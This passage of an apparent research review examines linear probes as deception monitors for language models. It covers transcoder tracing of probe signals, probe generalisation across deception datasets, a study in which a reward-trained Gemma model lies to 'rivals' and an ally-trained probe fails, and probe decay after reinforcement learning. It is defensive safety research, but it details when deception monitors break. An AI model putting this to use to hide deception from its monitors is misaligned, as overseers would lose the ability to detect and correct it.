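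They also pushed the activation towards the probe's answer. At the end of training, this raised the model's accuracy on one set of 400 questions from 32% to 75%, but at an early checkpoint it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At that early checkpoint, pushing towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer fixed 56. So the later layers could already respond to this kind of push, even though the probe's answer was often wrong.

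Such repairs don't show that the unedited model uses that direction when it answers.

### Tracing where a probe's signal comes from

Most of the tests so far follow a variable forwards, from the probed layer to the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trace the probe's signal back to earlier parts of the network. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP using a few features at a time, and draw a graph of how these features contribute to the probe's score. They then draw a second graph for the model's next token and compare the two.

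These are the results for two of their probes in Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features that affect the probe are largely separate from those that determine the next token. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where the shared features matter most. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph did not change the probe's score.

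Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text rely on separate mechanisms. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because the next token often need not depend on the concept. In one of their examples, a report quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform", where "removed" is a likely next word. The model might use its representation of toxicity several words later, or when someone asks whether the message was abusive. A fairer test would use an output that should change with the concept.

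The traces are more useful for showing what a probe reads. Much of the toxicity probe's signal came from two features in the first layer, one that responds to insults about people's intelligence and one that responds to swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was active on both positive and negative reviews, so it seems to recognise film reviews. An important feature for truthfulness responds to place names, which makes sense because the dataset is full of statements like "The capital of France is Berlin". A researcher could use these traces to predict some of the conditions in which each probe would fail.

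### Does a monitor have to be faithful?

A monitor can work without reading a variable the model uses, as long as the correlation it relies on holds. Some results suggest this correlation can hold across a fairly wide range of settings. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests involving concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

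*Rift* (2026) also supports this view. It reports that a deception probe built on Qwen works on two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and on other prompt formats and languages. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the experimenters padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the language tests, and the signal remained. This makes it less likely that the probe relies on a crude shortcut, although lies told on instruction may still share a feature that other lies lack.

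Other results are much less encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' on ten deception datasets, using Gemma-2-9B. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 where the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.374 on one set from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they know are false. On that set, the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

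Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the examples. But these probes could be using anything that distinguishes honest from deceptive answers in one dataset, including style.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 71% of the variation between probes. The best general-purpose wording raised the mean AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best of a set of more specific wordings for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. They recommend building probes for particular kinds of deception.

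#### A probe that learned the wrong variable

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a monitor can fail completely while the information it needs is still there. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully when an ally asks for it and flip when a rival asks. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time.

A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

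With allies, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer (the one the model should give), so the training labels don't determine which of the two the probe reads. The same problem arose earlier when a = b. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer is always wrong about the truth. If its AUROC for the truth is 0.006, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 0.994.

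The labels alone don't determine which variable the probe will follow. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-trained probes still mostly ranked the truth correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Jayabahu found a similar ambiguity in 14 versions of a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. On one version, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from another prompt both scored perfectly in conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the carried-over probe's was 0.986. Validation on honest conversations could not have shown which probe was the better monitor.

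The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the two variables. The probe may also read a copy of the bit left over from the prompt. Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

#### What faithfulness would add

If the successful probe does read a leftover copy, it is unfaithful but still a perfect monitor for this game. The failed probe may well have followed a variable that the model uses to choose its answer. A monitor therefore needs to read the variable its operator cares about, whether or not the model uses it. Training data that separates that variable from others the probe could read instead may help more than evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

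Correlations can also break when the model changes. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which the mean AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training was not designed to fool the probe. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's study, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning on code fell from 86% accuracy to 71%, while probes refitted during the training fell only to 79%, so part of the loss came from keeping the old probe.

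Faithfulness should help most when a model is trained further after the probe is fitted. If deceptive behaviour depends on a variable, training can't remove that variable without changing the behaviour or replacing the mechanism, but it can remove a by-product that no later layer reads without affecting the model's output. Training could also move a variable that the model uses to a different direction, where the old probe would miss it, so even a faithful probe needs new checks after each update.

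The evidence for this advantage is still indirect. A proper test would take many deception probes that are equally accurate on their training data, measure how well swaps along each one control the deceptive behaviour, and check whether the probes with more control stay more accurate on new data and after further training. Until someone runs this test, an operator who can collect labelled examples from the conditions of use has good reason to rely on them. The case for demanding faithfulness is strongest for kinds of deception that nobody has examples of yet, because an operator cannot check that the correlation still holds there.
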